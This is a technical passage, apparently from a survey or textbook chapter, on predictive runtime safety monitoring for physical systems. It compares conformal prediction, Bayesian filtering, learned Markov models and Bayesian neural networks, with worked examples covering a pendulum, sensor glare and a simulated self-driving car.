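Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, build on a classical result that describes this variation. Sorted by size, 100 scores divide the range of possible scores into 101 gaps. A new case falls into each gap with some unknown probability, and the 101 probabilities add up to 1. If the examples are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every way of dividing up that total is equally likely, whatever the predictor and the data. Actual coverage is the sum of the first 91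 probabilities, so it follows a beta distribution with

mean = 91/101 ≈ 90.1%

standard deviation = √(91 × 10 / (101² × 102)) ≈ 3.0 percentage points.

About 45% of such calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and 5% to 6% give coverage below 85%. The standard deviation of coverage falls to about 0.9 points with 1,000 examples and about 0.4 with the 6,000 used for the pendulum. The problem is therefore small for simulated systems but serious for medical scans or rare faults.

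Bayesian quadrature, which gives the paper its name, is a way of estimating an integral when one knows the function at only a few points. One puts a prior on the function, updates it with the known values, and gets a probability distribution for the integral. Here the integral is the monitor's expected loss, and the known values are its losses on the calibration examples. Snell and Griffiths avoid having to choose a prior by assuming the worst within each gap:

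L⁺ = U₁ℓ₁ + U₂ℓ₂ + … + U₁₀₀ℓ₁₀₀ + U₁₀₁B.

The ℓ's are the losses in increasing order, B is the largest possible loss, and the U's are the random probabilities of the gaps. Using the mean of L⁺ gives the standard conformal rule. The designer can also simulate the full distribution of L⁺ by drawing the U's many times, and so set requirements on more than the average.

For example, a designer might want to be 95% sure that coverage is at least 90%. With 100 examples, the cut-off then has to be the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. This raises average coverage to 95% but leads to larger prediction sets and more rejections. A false negative can also be given a larger loss than a false alarm.

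This use of Bayesian reasoning takes little computation because it needs no distribution over weights, and it works with any predictor. For plain coverage, it gives the same cut-off as the frequentist theory of tolerance regions, which is also the source of the result about the gaps. Its guarantee, like the standard conformal one, no longer holds if the mix of weather changes.

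## Monitoring from noisy and incomplete observations

Bortolussi and colleagues tested their monitors only on exact states, but they expected the Bayesian ones to do better under noise and partial observability, where sensors show only part of the system's state.

The expectation is plausible because one observation can fit several hidden states, and these may call for different verdicts. The inverted pendulum is a good example. In a follow-up study from 2021, Cairoli and colleagues hid the rod's angle and speed from the monitor and gave it only a noisy reading of the pendulum's energy, which they define as

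reading = speed / 2 + cos(angle) − 1.

The cosine is the same for a lean to the left and a lean to the right. Suppose a rod leans 25 degrees to the right and is turning right at 0.5 radians per unit of time. Its reading is 0.156. A rod that leans 25 degrees to the left and is turning right at the same speed also gives 0.156. Under the study's controller, a rod with starting angle θ₀ and starting speed ω₀ then follows

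θ(t) = [θ₀ + (θ₀ + ω₀) × t] × e^(−t).

The rod on the right swings out to about 31 degrees, exceeding the study's 30-degree limit, while the rod on the left returns towards upright. No monitor can tell these states apart using only one reading.

Later readings help distinguish the two rods. After 0.1 units of time, the reading has fallen by about 0.085 for the rod on the right and about 0.008 for the rod on the left. The sensor noise has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so one more reading isn't enough to tell them apart reliably, but a longer sequence is.

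Until then, a probability distribution over the hidden state can represent both possibilities, unlike a single best guess. The two angles average to zero, so an estimator that averages them would report that the rod is upright, which is the safest position.

### The conformal monitor with hidden states

Cairoli and colleagues tested six simulated systems with deterministic equations, so a simulator could label every state. The pendulum, nerve cell, water tanks and helicopter came from the earlier work, while a pair of coupled oscillators and a model of enzyme activity were new.

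The helicopter monitor receives only one of 28 variables, the altitude. The enzyme monitor receives six of seven variables, but the missing one determines whether the system is unsafe. The water tank monitor receives all three levels, so its observations are noisy but complete.

For each system there were 50,000 training sequences of 32 time steps, 8,500 calibration sequences and 10,000 test sequences. The study compared two designs:

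- **End-to-end:** one network goes directly from the noisy readings to "safe" or "unsafe".
- **Two-step:** one network reconstructs the hidden states from the readings, and another classifies the reconstructed states.

In the two-step design, the classifier first learns from exact states, but in use it receives slightly wrong estimates of them. Cairoli and colleagues therefore trained the estimator and classifier together in a final phase, so the classifier could adapt to the estimator's errors. Training took about 40 minutes, compared with 15 for the end-to-end design. Both designs used conformal confidence and credibility to decide when to reject a prediction.

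The next table gives accuracy, detection rate and rejection rate for five of the systems, in percent.

| System | End-to-end | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.27 / 93.48 / 27.32 | 98.42 / 91.14 / 10.01 |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.19 / 100.00 / 5.75 | 99.68 / 100.00 / 3.51 |
| Water tanks | 98.93 / 95.51 / 7.45 | 98.93 / 96.26 / 10.46 |
| Enzyme model | 98.88 / 99.11 / 7.39 | 99.24 / 100.00 / 6.11 |
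| Helicopter | 99.63 / 100.00 / 8.47 | 99.84 / 100.00 / 4.03 |

The two-step design was usually better, probably because its training also used the true states. The exception was the water tanks, where the sensors already measure every variable, so a state estimator adds less information.

On the pendulum, the end-to-end monitor had a higher detection rate than the two-step monitor, but its network also made about twice as many errors. By the paper's error counts, the end-to-end monitor missed 21 errors in 10,000 predictions and the two-step monitor missed 13. The end-to-end monitor also rejected more predictions (2,732, compared with 1,001).

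The comparison changes if only false negatives matter. The end-to-end monitor missed 7 of them and the two-step monitor 10, so each false negative avoided cost about 577 extra rejections. (With counts this small, the difference of three could easily be chance.)

A monitor that hands over control in more than a quarter of cases would be hard to use. Active learning lowered the end-to-end rejection rate on the pendulum to 15.44%, but missed errors rose from 21 to 37.

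Conformal coverage on the pendulum was close to the 95% target, at 95.30% for the end-to-end design and 94.85% for the two-step design. This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which applies when the input is the sequence of readings and does not require knowing the hidden state.

Coverage is still a poor measure of missed errors. On the helicopter, the end-to-end network was right 99.63% of the time, but coverage was 95.03%, and the same percentage of sets contained one label. The simplest explanation is that every one-label set contained the correct label and all the other sets were empty.

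### Kalman filters and the neural estimator

The study also compared its neural state estimator with two standard methods, an unscented Kalman filter and moving horizon estimation. A Kalman filter is a Bayesian filter, which means it updates a probability distribution over the hidden state with each new observation. It represents this distribution as a normal distribution. The unscented version handles nonlinear systems by passing a few chosen points through the system's equations and fitting a normal distribution to the results. Moving horizon estimation searches for the sequence of states that best explains a recent window of readings.

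The table shows the average error of the reconstructed states, relative to the range of the state values.

| System | Neural estimator | Unscented Kalman filter | Moving horizon estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.023 | 0.199 | 0.140 |
| Nerve cell | 0.012 | 0.552 | 0.714 |
| Coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Water tanks | 0.009 | 0.032 | 1.329 |
| Enzyme model | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
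| Helicopter | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.122 |

The neural estimator performed best on all six systems, sometimes by a wide margin. On the pendulum, this may be partly because the states that fit a reading can form two separate groups, one on each side of upright, and a single normal distribution can't represent both.

That explanation doesn't work for the helicopter, whose equations are linear. For a linear system with normal noise and a normally distributed starting state, a correctly specified Kalman filter has the smallest average squared error of any method that uses the same readings. The neural estimator must therefore have had some other advantage. It had learned from 50,000 sequences which starting states are common. It also used the whole sequence of readings to estimate each state, while a filter uses only the readings up to that point.

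The comparison covers only best guesses and leaves out the filter's distribution around its guess, which a monitor would use to decide whether to reject. These results therefore don't show that Bayesian filtering is a poor basis for a monitor. Cairoli and colleagues didn't build a monitor on the Kalman filter or train a Bayesian neural network. All the uncertainty measures in their monitors were conformal, so they didn't test what Bortolussi and colleagues had predicted.

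### Uncertainty about states and uncertainty about weights

A monitor can use Bayesian inference to estimate the system's hidden state or the weights of a neural network. These two uses differ greatly in the computation and assumptions they require.

| | Distribution over hidden states | Distribution over network weights |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | What the system is doing now | Which network describes the system |
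| Source of the prior | The previous estimate, moved forward with the equations of motion | Usually a convention, such as a standard normal distribution |
| Source of the likelihood | Sensor noise, which engineers can measure | The labels in the training set |
| When it changes | With every reading | When engineers retrain the network |
| Unknowns for the pendulum | 2 | 261 in the fully observed experiment |

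The distribution over states often takes little computation. For the pendulum, engineers could divide angle and speed into 100 steps each and update 10,000 probabilities after each reading. This doesn't scale to the helicopter, where even ten steps per variable would give 10^28 combinations. Large systems need an approximation, such as the Kalman filter's normal distribution or a particle filter, which tracks a sample of possible states.

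Bortolussi and colleagues put their distribution over the network's weights, which probably would not help much with hidden states. If half of the training examples with the pendulum reading of 0.156 were dangerous, every network that fits the data well would give a probability of danger near 50%. The variance between networks would therefore be low, even though the case is maximally ambiguous. The mean of 50% would show this ambiguity, but an ordinary network would output 50% too.

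An ordinary neural network with plenty of training data generally learns the approximate probability of danger given the sensor readings. A Bayesian filter calculates the same probability from the system's equations and the sensor noise. When the network is trained on 50,000 simulated sequences, a distribution over its weights adds little. The distribution should be more useful when labelled data are scarce, because different networks can then fit the data equally well.

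The filter has an advantage when the sensors change, because engineers can enter the new noise level without retraining. The conformal monitors had no such setting. When Cairoli and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the sensor noise on the water tanks from 0.1 to 0.5, in a system whose safe range of water levels is only 1 unit wide, accuracy and detection fell and the monitors rejected more predictions. The researchers suggest treating a rise in rejections as a warning that something is wrong.

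A distribution over weights also brings back the tuning problem. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses Bayesian recurrent networks, which process readings in sequence, to predict a range of future values and check whether that range satisfies a safety requirement. The quality of the results depended on how the network estimated its uncertainty, including the fraction of units that dropout switches off. The paper therefore adds a procedure for choosing these settings by their effect on the monitor's verdicts. Cairoli and colleagues object that the networks' uncertainty still may not match their actual errors, so guarantees based on it aren't valid.

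### A filter worked by hand

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an obstacle is in a car's path. A sensor raises an alarm in 90% of readings when there is an obstacle and in 10% of readings when there is none. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds:

new odds = old odds × P(alarm | obstacle) / P(alarm | no obstacle).

Each alarm therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the sensor's errors are independent, three alarms in a row give:

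| Alarms so far | Odds of an obstacle | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 : 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 : 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 : 99 | 88% |

A reading without an alarm divides the odds by 9, so it cancels one alarm.

A full filter also allows for change between readings. If an obstacle has a 1% chance of appearing before the next reading, and one that is already there stays, the 8.3% probability of an obstacle after the first alarm rises to 8.3% + 1% × 91.7% ≈ 9.3%. The filter then updates this figure with the next reading.

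When the car should brake depends on how bad a collision is compared with a needless stop. If a collision is 20 times as bad, the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so one alarm is enough. If the two are equally bad, the car should wait for the third alarm.

These calculations rely on independent errors, and real sensor errors are often correlated. Low sun that causes a false alarm in one reading will probably cause one in the next. Suppose that when there is no obstacle, glare affects 5% of approaches and triggers an alarm in every reading. Random errors, at a rate of about 5.3% on the other approaches, bring the overall false alarm rate to the same 10%. The chance of three false alarms in a row is then

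0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%,

instead of the 0.1% that independence implies. An obstacle still produces three alarms 72.9% of the time, so the correct odds are about 0.729 : (99 × 0.050), a probability of 13%. The simple filter reports 88%.

More readings make this worse. After ten alarms, the simple filter gives odds of about 35 million to 1 that there is an obstacle, but the correct probability is below 7%. The correct probability has fallen since the third alarm because a real obstacle would probably have gone undetected at least once in ten readings, while glare sets off the alarm every time.

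Correlated misses are more dangerous. After three quiet readings, the simple filter lowers the probability of an obstacle from 1% to about 0.0014%. If a dirty lens causes all the misses and blocks every reading on the approaches it affects, the correct probability is about 0.14%, a hundred times higher.

Engineers can repair the filter by adding the fault to the hidden state. The filter then tracks four combinations (obstacle or none, glare or none) instead of two, which takes almost no extra computation. But engineers must first think of the fault and estimate how often it occurs and how long it lasts.

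### From a distribution over states to a verdict

A filter estimates the system's current state, but a predictive monitor must also work out which states the system could reach. Cairoli and colleagues describe a vehicle monitor by Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2020) that does both. It combines Bayesian state estimation with reachable sets computed in advance, which leaves less to compute while the vehicle is moving.

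If a filter gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three regions of the state space, and the stored sets show that only the third region can lead to a collision, the probability of danger is at most 10%. The stored sets come with a proof, but Cairoli and colleagues point out that the estimation step, which produces the probabilities, has no guarantee of correctness. The glare example shows how much that can matter.

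Their own method had a different limitation, in that it assumed deterministic systems. Cairoli and colleagues still called partial observability in nondeterministic systems an open problem in their 2023 tutorial. Assuming determinism is a serious restriction for a landing aircraft, because a vehicle near the runway may stop or drive on.

### Learned Markov models

A hidden Markov model is a natural choice for random systems of this kind. It has a finite number of hidden states, a probability for each move between states, and a probability for each observation in each state. A Bayesian filter for such a model works as in the obstacle example, but with more states.

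The model's probabilities usually have to come from data, and some situations are rare. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, therefore learn an interval for each transition probability instead of a single value. When all the observed frequencies from a state lie within their current intervals, the method updates each bound by

new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N),

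where N is the number of visits to the state in the new data, k is the number of times the transition followed, and n is the weight of the earlier evidence. Suppose an interval starts at 1% to 99% with a weight of 10. After 100 visits with 10 transitions, it runs from 9.2% to 18.1%. After another 10,000 visits with 1,000 transitions, it runs from 9.99% to 10.09%.

The two bounds behave like Bayesian estimates, one with a very low prior and one with a very high prior, so the method doesn't have to pick a single arbitrary prior. The monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals allows. In states that the data rarely cover, the intervals stay wide, so the monitor's risk estimates are cautious. If new data contradict the current intervals, the method gives less weight to the old evidence.

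To choose where to collect more data, the method also computes the gap between the lowest and highest risks for sample sequences of observations, and simulates more runs from the situations where the gap is too wide.

Skurka and colleagues compared this monitor with the 2021 conformal monitor for partial observability and with a simple regression. The tests included an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, one robot trying to track another, and a game of snakes and ladders. The benchmark was an ideal monitor that uses the true probabilities but still makes mistakes because it receives only the observations.

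The interval monitor usually had fewer false negatives than the ideal monitor and only slightly more false alarms. The conformal monitor was much less accurate. A version of the interval monitor that learned single probabilities instead of intervals underestimated the risk in almost half of the test sequences for the smaller robot model.

This is good evidence for Bayesian tracking of hidden states in random systems, but it isn't a fair comparison with conformal prediction in general. Skurka and colleagues attribute the conformal monitor's poor accuracy to its design for deterministic systems. The interval monitor also had extra information, because the designers specified which states exist and which transitions are possible. When they left out some of the variables in snakes and ladders, it sometimes underestimated the risk, so a wrong model is still a problem even with wide intervals on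 its probabilities.

Computing times don't follow the usual pattern either. On the larger robot model, with 2,161 states, the interval model took about 110 seconds to learn and the conformal monitor about 345 seconds, although only the conformal monitor used a graphics card. In operation, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate and the conformal monitor 1.6. Model size is the harder limit. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one, and a run on a model with 21,520 states didn't finish within 12 hours.

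Neither this comparison nor the 2021 follow-up includes a Bayesian neural network, so neither tests what Bortolussi and colleagues predicted for their own monitors. A direct test would run the VI, HMC and conformal monitors on the same noisy readings.

### Why readings from one run are not exchangeable

Dependence between successive observations is a problem for conformal monitors as well as for filters, because it breaks exchangeability, the assumption that the observations are equally likely in any order. A filling tank might have levels of 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9, but it would not produce them in the order 4.8, 4.6, 4.9, 4.7.

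The overlap between inputs adds to the dependence. If a monitor uses the last 32 readings, consecutive inputs share 31 of them, so an unusual disturbance can cause a long series of errors.

Cairoli and colleagues repeated their experiment with overlapping sequences of this kind. The calibration set contained 85,000 sequences, 100 from each of 850 simulated runs. If all the sequences from a run succeeded or failed together, they would provide only as much information as 850 independent examples, and the standard error of a measured coverage of 95% would be 0.75 percentage points instead of 0.075.

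Measured coverage stayed between 93.4% and 95.9% on all six systems, probably because the calibration and test sequences came from many runs of the same kind, so the dependence within each run largely averaged out. A team that calibrated its monitor on one long drive in clear weather could not count on similar coverage.

The monitors themselves did worse on this data. On the pendulum, the two-step design's rejection rate rose from 10% to 31%. On the nerve cell, its network was right only 90.37% of the time, and the monitor caught 81.93% of the errors. That leaves

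10,000 × 9.63% × 18.07% ≈ 174

missed errors per 10,000 predictions, even after the monitor had rejected more than a quarter of them. Coverage in the same test was 95.01%, almost exactly on target.

Cairoli and colleagues suggest that strongly correlated sequences may cover the possible states poorly, and that a recurrent network might suit such data better. Whatever the cause, average coverage doesn't show whether errors come singly or in long series. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, the errors could be scattered over all the runs, or one run in twenty could be wrong from start to finish. When errors are scattered, the monitor has another chance to be right at the next reading, which it lacks during a long series of errors.

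### Error bounds for whole runs

The dependence within a run stops mattering if each run counts as a single example. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use this idea to bound the error of a state estimator:

1. Simulate 500 runs and record the true and the estimated state every 0.02 seconds for 5 seconds.
2. Find the largest estimation error in each run.
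3. Sort these 500 numbers and take the 476th smallest, since 0.95 × 501 rounds up to 476.

In their example, a vehicle steers around obstacles using only noisy position measurements. With at least 95% probability, the error in a new run stays below 0.0742 at all the sampling times. A separate 95% guarantee for each sampling time would be much weaker, because it would allow about 12 failures in every run of 250 steps.

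The bound then has to cover the gaps between sampling times. Jahanshahi and Chen assume a limit on how fast the error can grow, so the bound rises only to about 0.0745 just before the next sample. Their controller enlarges each obstacle by this margin and also allows for the estimator's reaction to noise. The guarantee covers the vehicle's true position for the whole run, and in the tests the vehicle stayed safe more often than the required 95%.

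The method needs the true states during calibration, which usually come from a simulator or additional instruments. New runs must also resemble the calibration runs. Since each new bound changes the controller, Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the bound stops changing.

A guarantee for a whole run can require a larger error margin than a guarantee for a single moment. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) compared the two for monitors that estimate distances and other safety quantities from images. One guarantee held with 90% probability at a random moment of a run, and the other held with 90% probability at all moments at once. The monitor subtracts the error margin from its estimate and certifies a moment as safe only if the result is still positive.

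In a simulated crossing with pedestrians, one monitor checked whether the way ahead was clear at the current and previous time steps. The way was clear in every test case. Switching from a guarantee for a random moment to one for the whole run raised the error margin from 0.21 to 6.67 and lowered the share of moments certified as safe from 98.6% to 53.0%. On images generated from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, the same switch lowered the share from 98.1% to 78.8%.

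If an uncertain verdict triggers a fallback, the whole-run guarantee would therefore stop the simulated robot in nearly half of the moments when the way is clear. (Adaptive conformal methods, such as the one by Wu and colleagues, guarantee only the long-run average instead.)

The way a monitor combines successive estimates also matters. To check whether the way had been clear for 17 time steps in a row, Hoxha and colleagues tried three methods, each with a 90% guarantee at a random moment:

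| Method | Error margin | Moments certified as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the allowed 10% error among the 17 steps | 6.68 | 36.2% |
| Calibrate on the largest error among the 17 steps | 2.25 | 60.0% |
| Predict the worst value over the 17 steps directly and calibrate that | 0.56 | 87.4% |

Dividing the error among the steps leaves each one an allowance of only about 0.6%, as if failures at different steps never coincided. They often do, so much of the allowance goes unused. The other two methods use the calibration runs to estimate how errors occur together.

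Jahanshahi and Chen's margin is also the same size at every moment, whether the readings identify one state or fit two different states. A Bayesian filter might help with this weakness. Engineers could scale the margin by the filter's estimate of its own spread, much as Cairoli and colleagues suggest for Bayesian predictors, and calibrate on the largest ratio of actual error to estimated spread in each run. The whole-run guarantee would still hold if the filter's noise model were wrong, as long as the runs were exchangeable, though a bad model could make the margins too wide to be useful. Neither 2026 paper tries this combination, but it would take little extra work to add wherever a filter is already running.

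## A simulated self-driving car in unfamiliar conditions

Most of the monitors described so far were tested on data much like their calibration data. But a car that learned to drive at noon in clear weather will eventually have to drive in rain. Bayesian methods should be most useful in such unfamiliar conditions, because networks that make similar predictions on familiar images may make different predictions on new ones. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*.

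The controller was a version of PilotNet, an Nvidia network that turns front-camera images directly into steering angles. It received 64 by 48 pixel greyscale images and chose among steering angles from −1 to 1, grouped in steps of 0.1. The training data covered a right turn on a roundabout and a straight road with and without a stationary vehicle, always in clear weather at noon.

The controller was trained with Monte Carlo dropout, VI and HMC, but only its last layers were Bayesian. For VI and HMC, the earlier layers came from the dropout network and had fixed weights. All the sampled networks therefore extract the same features from an image and can differ only in how they steer given those features. If rain produces features that look like those of an ordinary dry road, the networks will produce similar steering outputs and the monitor will not raise a warning.

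### Dropout as approximate inference

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At every training step, it switches off a random set of a network's units, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the network many times on the same image, and uses the mean and spread of the outputs.

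Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that this is a form of variational inference. The simple family of distributions consists of networks in which

weights leaving a unit = learned weights × z,

where z is 1 if the unit stays on and 0 if dropout switches it off. Ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, minimises the divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks several Gaussian processes. An approximate posterior therefore comes free with a network that engineers would have trained anyway. VI with normal distributions, by contrast, doubles the number of parameters.

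Dropout's family of approximating distributions is crude, though. Suppose dropout switches off 10% of units, and an output of 1 comes either from a single unit or from ten units that contribute 0.1 each. The mean output is 0.9 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0.3 with one unit and about 0.09 with ten. The spread therefore depends partly on how many units produce the output. It also needn't shrink with more data, because a fixed dropout rate keeps switching off the same share of units. Michelmore and colleagues used a version that learns the rates, which settled at 10%, 8% and 8% in the three layers.

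### Decision confidence and mutual information

Averaging the networks' steering angles can be dangerous. If half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average is straight ahead. Michelmore and colleagues instead chose the most likely angle and measured

decision confidence = share of sampled networks whose angle is within ε of the chosen one,

where ε is a tolerance set by the designer. If 55 of 100 networks steer left and 45 steer right, the car steers left with a decision confidence of 0.55.

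They also used mutual information, which separates disagreement between networks from doubt that all the networks share:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. With natural logarithms, it is 0 for a certain outcome and about 0.69 for two equally likely outcomes. If every network gives left and right 50% each, mutual information is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If half the networks give left 100% and the other half give right 100%, mutual information is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69.

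The monitor combined the two measures in three levels of warning:

| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake safely and ask the operator to take over |

Mutual information and decision confidence can both be high. This happens when each network assigns high probability to one angle, and the angles differ between networks but are close enough to fall within the tolerance.

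### Stopping near an obstacle

In the collision test, the car started 40 metres from an obstacle. In unfamiliar conditions, the VI controller's estimated probability of staying safe was 0.00 without the warnings and 0.90 with them (both ±0.05). In its training conditions, the estimate was 1.00, and the car never stopped to request help.

The 0.90 matters mainly because the car still drove normally away from the obstacle. A car that always braked would have scored 1.00 near the obstacle.

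The conditions were unfamiliar to the network, but the researchers chose the thresholds after watching the car approach the obstacle without the warnings and seeing where its uncertainty rose. The test therefore doesn't show whether the same thresholds would stop the car for a different hazard, which might cause a smaller rise in uncertainty.

### The roundabout in different weather

The second experiment measured how often each controller stayed within safety boundaries on the roundabout.

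| Method | Estimated safety across weathers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| VI | 0.91 | It sometimes veered into the centre lane |
| HMC | 0.766 | Its wide variance took more drives outside the boundaries |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 | It was perfect in the training weather but failed badly in rain |

Including rain lowered dropout's average from 0.87 to 0.58. Since 0.58 is two-thirds of 0.87, rain must have made up at least a third of the new average. If it was exactly a third, no drive in the rain was safe. On roads where it rains 5% of the time, dropout would average at least 0.95 × 0.87 ≈ 0.83. The ranking could therefore change with the climate, although the figures for VI and HMC would change too.

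HMC drove less safely than VI, although in theory HMC comes closer to the true posterior. As with the corrupted photographs, its wide variance may be correct, because the training data contain no rain and so don't determine how to steer in rain. VI tends to miss this kind of variance, which can make its steering steadier.

The roundabout test also measured how well the car drove rather than how well a monitor worked, since the paper describes no rule for when to stop the car in that test. Michelmore and colleagues don't report how many of the unsafe drives would have triggered a warning, or how many needless stops there would have been.

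This HMC run may also not have come close to the posterior. Each sample took 10 steps, while the large HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues needed about 70,000 per sample for a much bigger network. Ten steps may be enough for a few layers, but the self-driving paper reports no convergence check. The margins of 0.05 cover only chance variation between simulated drives, and retraining the network could also change the scores.

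Sensors can measure rain directly, so a monitor doesn't have to infer it from disagreement between networks. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose this approach for automated parking in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They feed measurements of rain, fog, light and speed into a Bayesian network, which here means a graph of conditional probabilities, not a neural network. The graph also includes the obstacle detector's uncertainty. The drawback is that engineers must identify the relevant conditions in advance.

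### A frequentist guarantee on a Bayesian estimate

The "statistical guarantees" in the title of the CARLA study come from a bound on sample size. Each simulated drive is either safe or unsafe, so the share of safe drives estimates the probability of safety. The estimate is within θ of the true probability, except with probability at most γ, if the number of drives satisfies

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

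For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this gives ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 737.8, so 738 drives are enough.

This guarantee is frequentist because it describes how often the estimate would be wrong over repeated sets of drives and uses no prior or posterior. It would also hold for an ordinary network or a human driver. It covers only the mix of roads and weather in the simulation.

The guarantee is weaker than a score of 1.00 suggests. Even if all 738 drives were safe, the true rate of unsafe drives could still be as high as about one in 250, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

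Michelmore and colleagues use the same formula for decision confidence, but they sample networks instead of drives. With 738 draws, they can estimate to within 5 percentage points the share of networks that agree with the decision. But the draws come from an approximate posterior, so if dropout approximates the true posterior badly, more draws only give a more precise estimate for the wrong distribution. The estimate also doesn't measure how likely the car is to crash.

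The number of draws matters more in real time, because the monitor needs a new set for each image. An earlier study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018), ran a similar network 128 times per image on a desktop PC and processed about 6 images a second. At that rate, roughly 770 runs a second, 738 runs would take almost a second. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 19 metres in that time.

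With only 128 runs, the guaranteed margin is

√(ln(40) / (2 × 128)) ≈ 0.12.

That is wider than the gap between the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. If the true decision confidence were 0.65, the estimate could fall anywhere from 0.53 to 0.77 and lead to any response from braking to carrying on.

Faster computers largely solve this problem. The runs are independent, so a graphics card can do many at once, and the CARLA networks only need to repeat their last layers. Higher precision still takes a lot of computation, since a margin of 1 point requires 18,445 draws. Higher confidence adds much less, as the monitor needs 1,915 draws per image for the 5-point margin to hold for all 360 images in a minute of driving, with 95% confidence overall.

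### The missing baselines

The CARLA study compares three Bayesian methods with each other but not with an ordinary network, a deep ensemble or a conformal monitor, so it can't show that the car needed Bayesian inference. An ordinary network's top probability might also have fallen near the obstacle, and checking it against a threshold would have required one run per image instead of hundreds.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, supply part of the missing comparison. They tested Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles in another simulator, Udacity's, on more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures. Some failures came from conditions such as snow and darkness, and others from faults the researchers deliberately introduced into the networks.

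The researchers set the alarm threshold using only normal driving, so they didn't need to observe the hazards first. Both methods predicted most failures several seconds in advance. The ensembles detected most of them with no false alarms, even with fairly few networks. Both methods also detected 6% to 15% more failures than monitors based on image reconstruction or on maps of the network's attention.

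This is good evidence that disagreement between networks can warn of trouble in unfamiliar conditions, but weaker evidence for VI or HMC, which the study didn't test. An ensemble needs no prior or sampler, so a team should try one before HMC, which requires tuning.

### Conformal prediction when conditions change

The simplest conformal way to handle distribution shift is to reweight the calibration set. Suppose 10% of the calibration examples are foggy, but the car is about to enter a valley where it is foggy half the time. Each foggy example then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clear one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. This restores average coverage if the engineers know the new mix and fog affects the predictor in the same way as before. Reweighting can't correct for snow if the calibration set has no snowy examples.

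Robust conformal prediction instead maintains a chosen level of coverage under any shift up to a chosen size. For example, if the shift changes the probability of any event by at most 8 percentage points, a monitor calibrated to 98% coverage still has at least 90%. If the shift could be 10 points or more, guaranteeing 90% would require 100% coverage in calibration, so the monitor would have to output the useless "safe or danger" every time.

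*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced adaptive conformal prediction, which assumes nothing about the shift and adjusts to its own errors. Wu and colleagues later extended it. Both versions adjust the error level δ after each prediction in the same way, but the original counts every miss equally, however much harm it does. With a target error rate of 0.1 and Gibbs and Candès's step of 0.005, a miss lowers δ by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, and a correct prediction raises it by 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005.

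The proof is short. Once δ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss and δ has to rise again. Similarly, once δ exceeds 1, the set is empty and δ has to fall. Since δ can't drift far, the misses and the correct predictions must balance out. After T predictions, the observed error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + step) / (T × step),

where δ₁ is the starting level. If δ₁ is also 0.1, this is 181/T. The guarantee is therefore empty for the first 181 predictions, or 18 seconds at ten predictions per second. After three minutes the error rate is within 10 points of the target, and after half an hour it is within 1 point.

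This guarantee doesn't protect the car at the first surprise. Suppose the car enters fog, every prediction error becomes larger than any in the calibration set, and the calibration set stays the same. Starting from 0.1, δ needs 23 misses in a row to fall below zero. At ten predictions per second and 20 metres per second, the car travels 46 metres with a monitor that is wrong every time. (A standard conformal monitor would go on missing for as long as the fog lasted.)

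A useless monitor can also easily meet the long-run average requirement. A monitor that used no sensor data and output an empty set at every tenth step and the set of all possible answers at the other nine would have an error rate of exactly 10%.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that enforcing average coverage too strictly can make a monitor worse in stable conditions. A perfectly calibrated monitor with a 10% error rate makes about 1,000 errors in 10,000 predictions, with a standard deviation of 30. A rule that keeps the count much closer to 1,000 has to compensate for chance by widening its sets after a run with more errors than expected and narrowing them after a run with fewer, so its coverage keeps fluctuating. This narrowing is dangerous in a car because the margins may be smallest after a long easy stretch, just as the fog begins.

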